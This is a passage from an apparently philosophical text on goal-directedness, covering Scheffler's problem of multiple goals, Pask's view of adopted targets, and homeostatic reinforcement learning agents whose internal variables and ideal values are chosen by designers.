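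This helps with Scheffler's problem of multiple goals, since we can ask the person in the car whether she wants to reach the post office or only the street it is on, and what she would do if the post office had closed. Her answers may be wrong, because people misreport their reasons. Nor does announcing a destination require a goal, since a recorded voice can announce that a lift is going to the ground floor when the lift has no goal. But her statements can affect her behaviour as well as describe it. If a friend tells her that the letter contains a mistake, she may turn round, even though nothing she can see or hear on the road has changed.

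Pask's distinction also shows that a target can come from someone else and still belong to the system that adopts it. The friend may have asked her to post the letter. Unlike a thermostat whose dial is turned, she can refuse the request, ask for a reason or suggest a better plan, so she judges the target even though she did not originate it. Her ability to discuss goals does not explain where her standard for judging it comes from, but it makes that standard easier to find, because we can ask what would have persuaded her to say no.

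### Artificial systems with internal needs

Designers of reinforcement learning programs usually choose the program's rewards. An artificial agent can instead compute its own rewards from internal variables. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) takes this approach, building on Keramati and Gutkin's theory, and reports that the theory can already reproduce behaviour such as risk aversion and the anticipation of needs. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes a moving version of Ashby's machine, which reconfigures itself at random when an essential variable crosses its bounds.

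Such machines can store targets and form new ones that no designer foresaw. An agent short of energy might learn to wait beside a door because someone usually brings a battery through it. But the designer still chose the variables and their ideal values or limits, so the agent judges waiting there by the designer's standard. The designer could let the agent adjust its ideal values too, but would then have to give it a way to decide which adjustments to keep.

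Making the variable the charge in the robot's own battery would make some difference, because the robot needs that charge to keep running, whereas it could keep running with the wrong value for an imaginary blood sugar. But Jonas's objection would still apply, because a robot with a flat battery will run again once someone recharges it.
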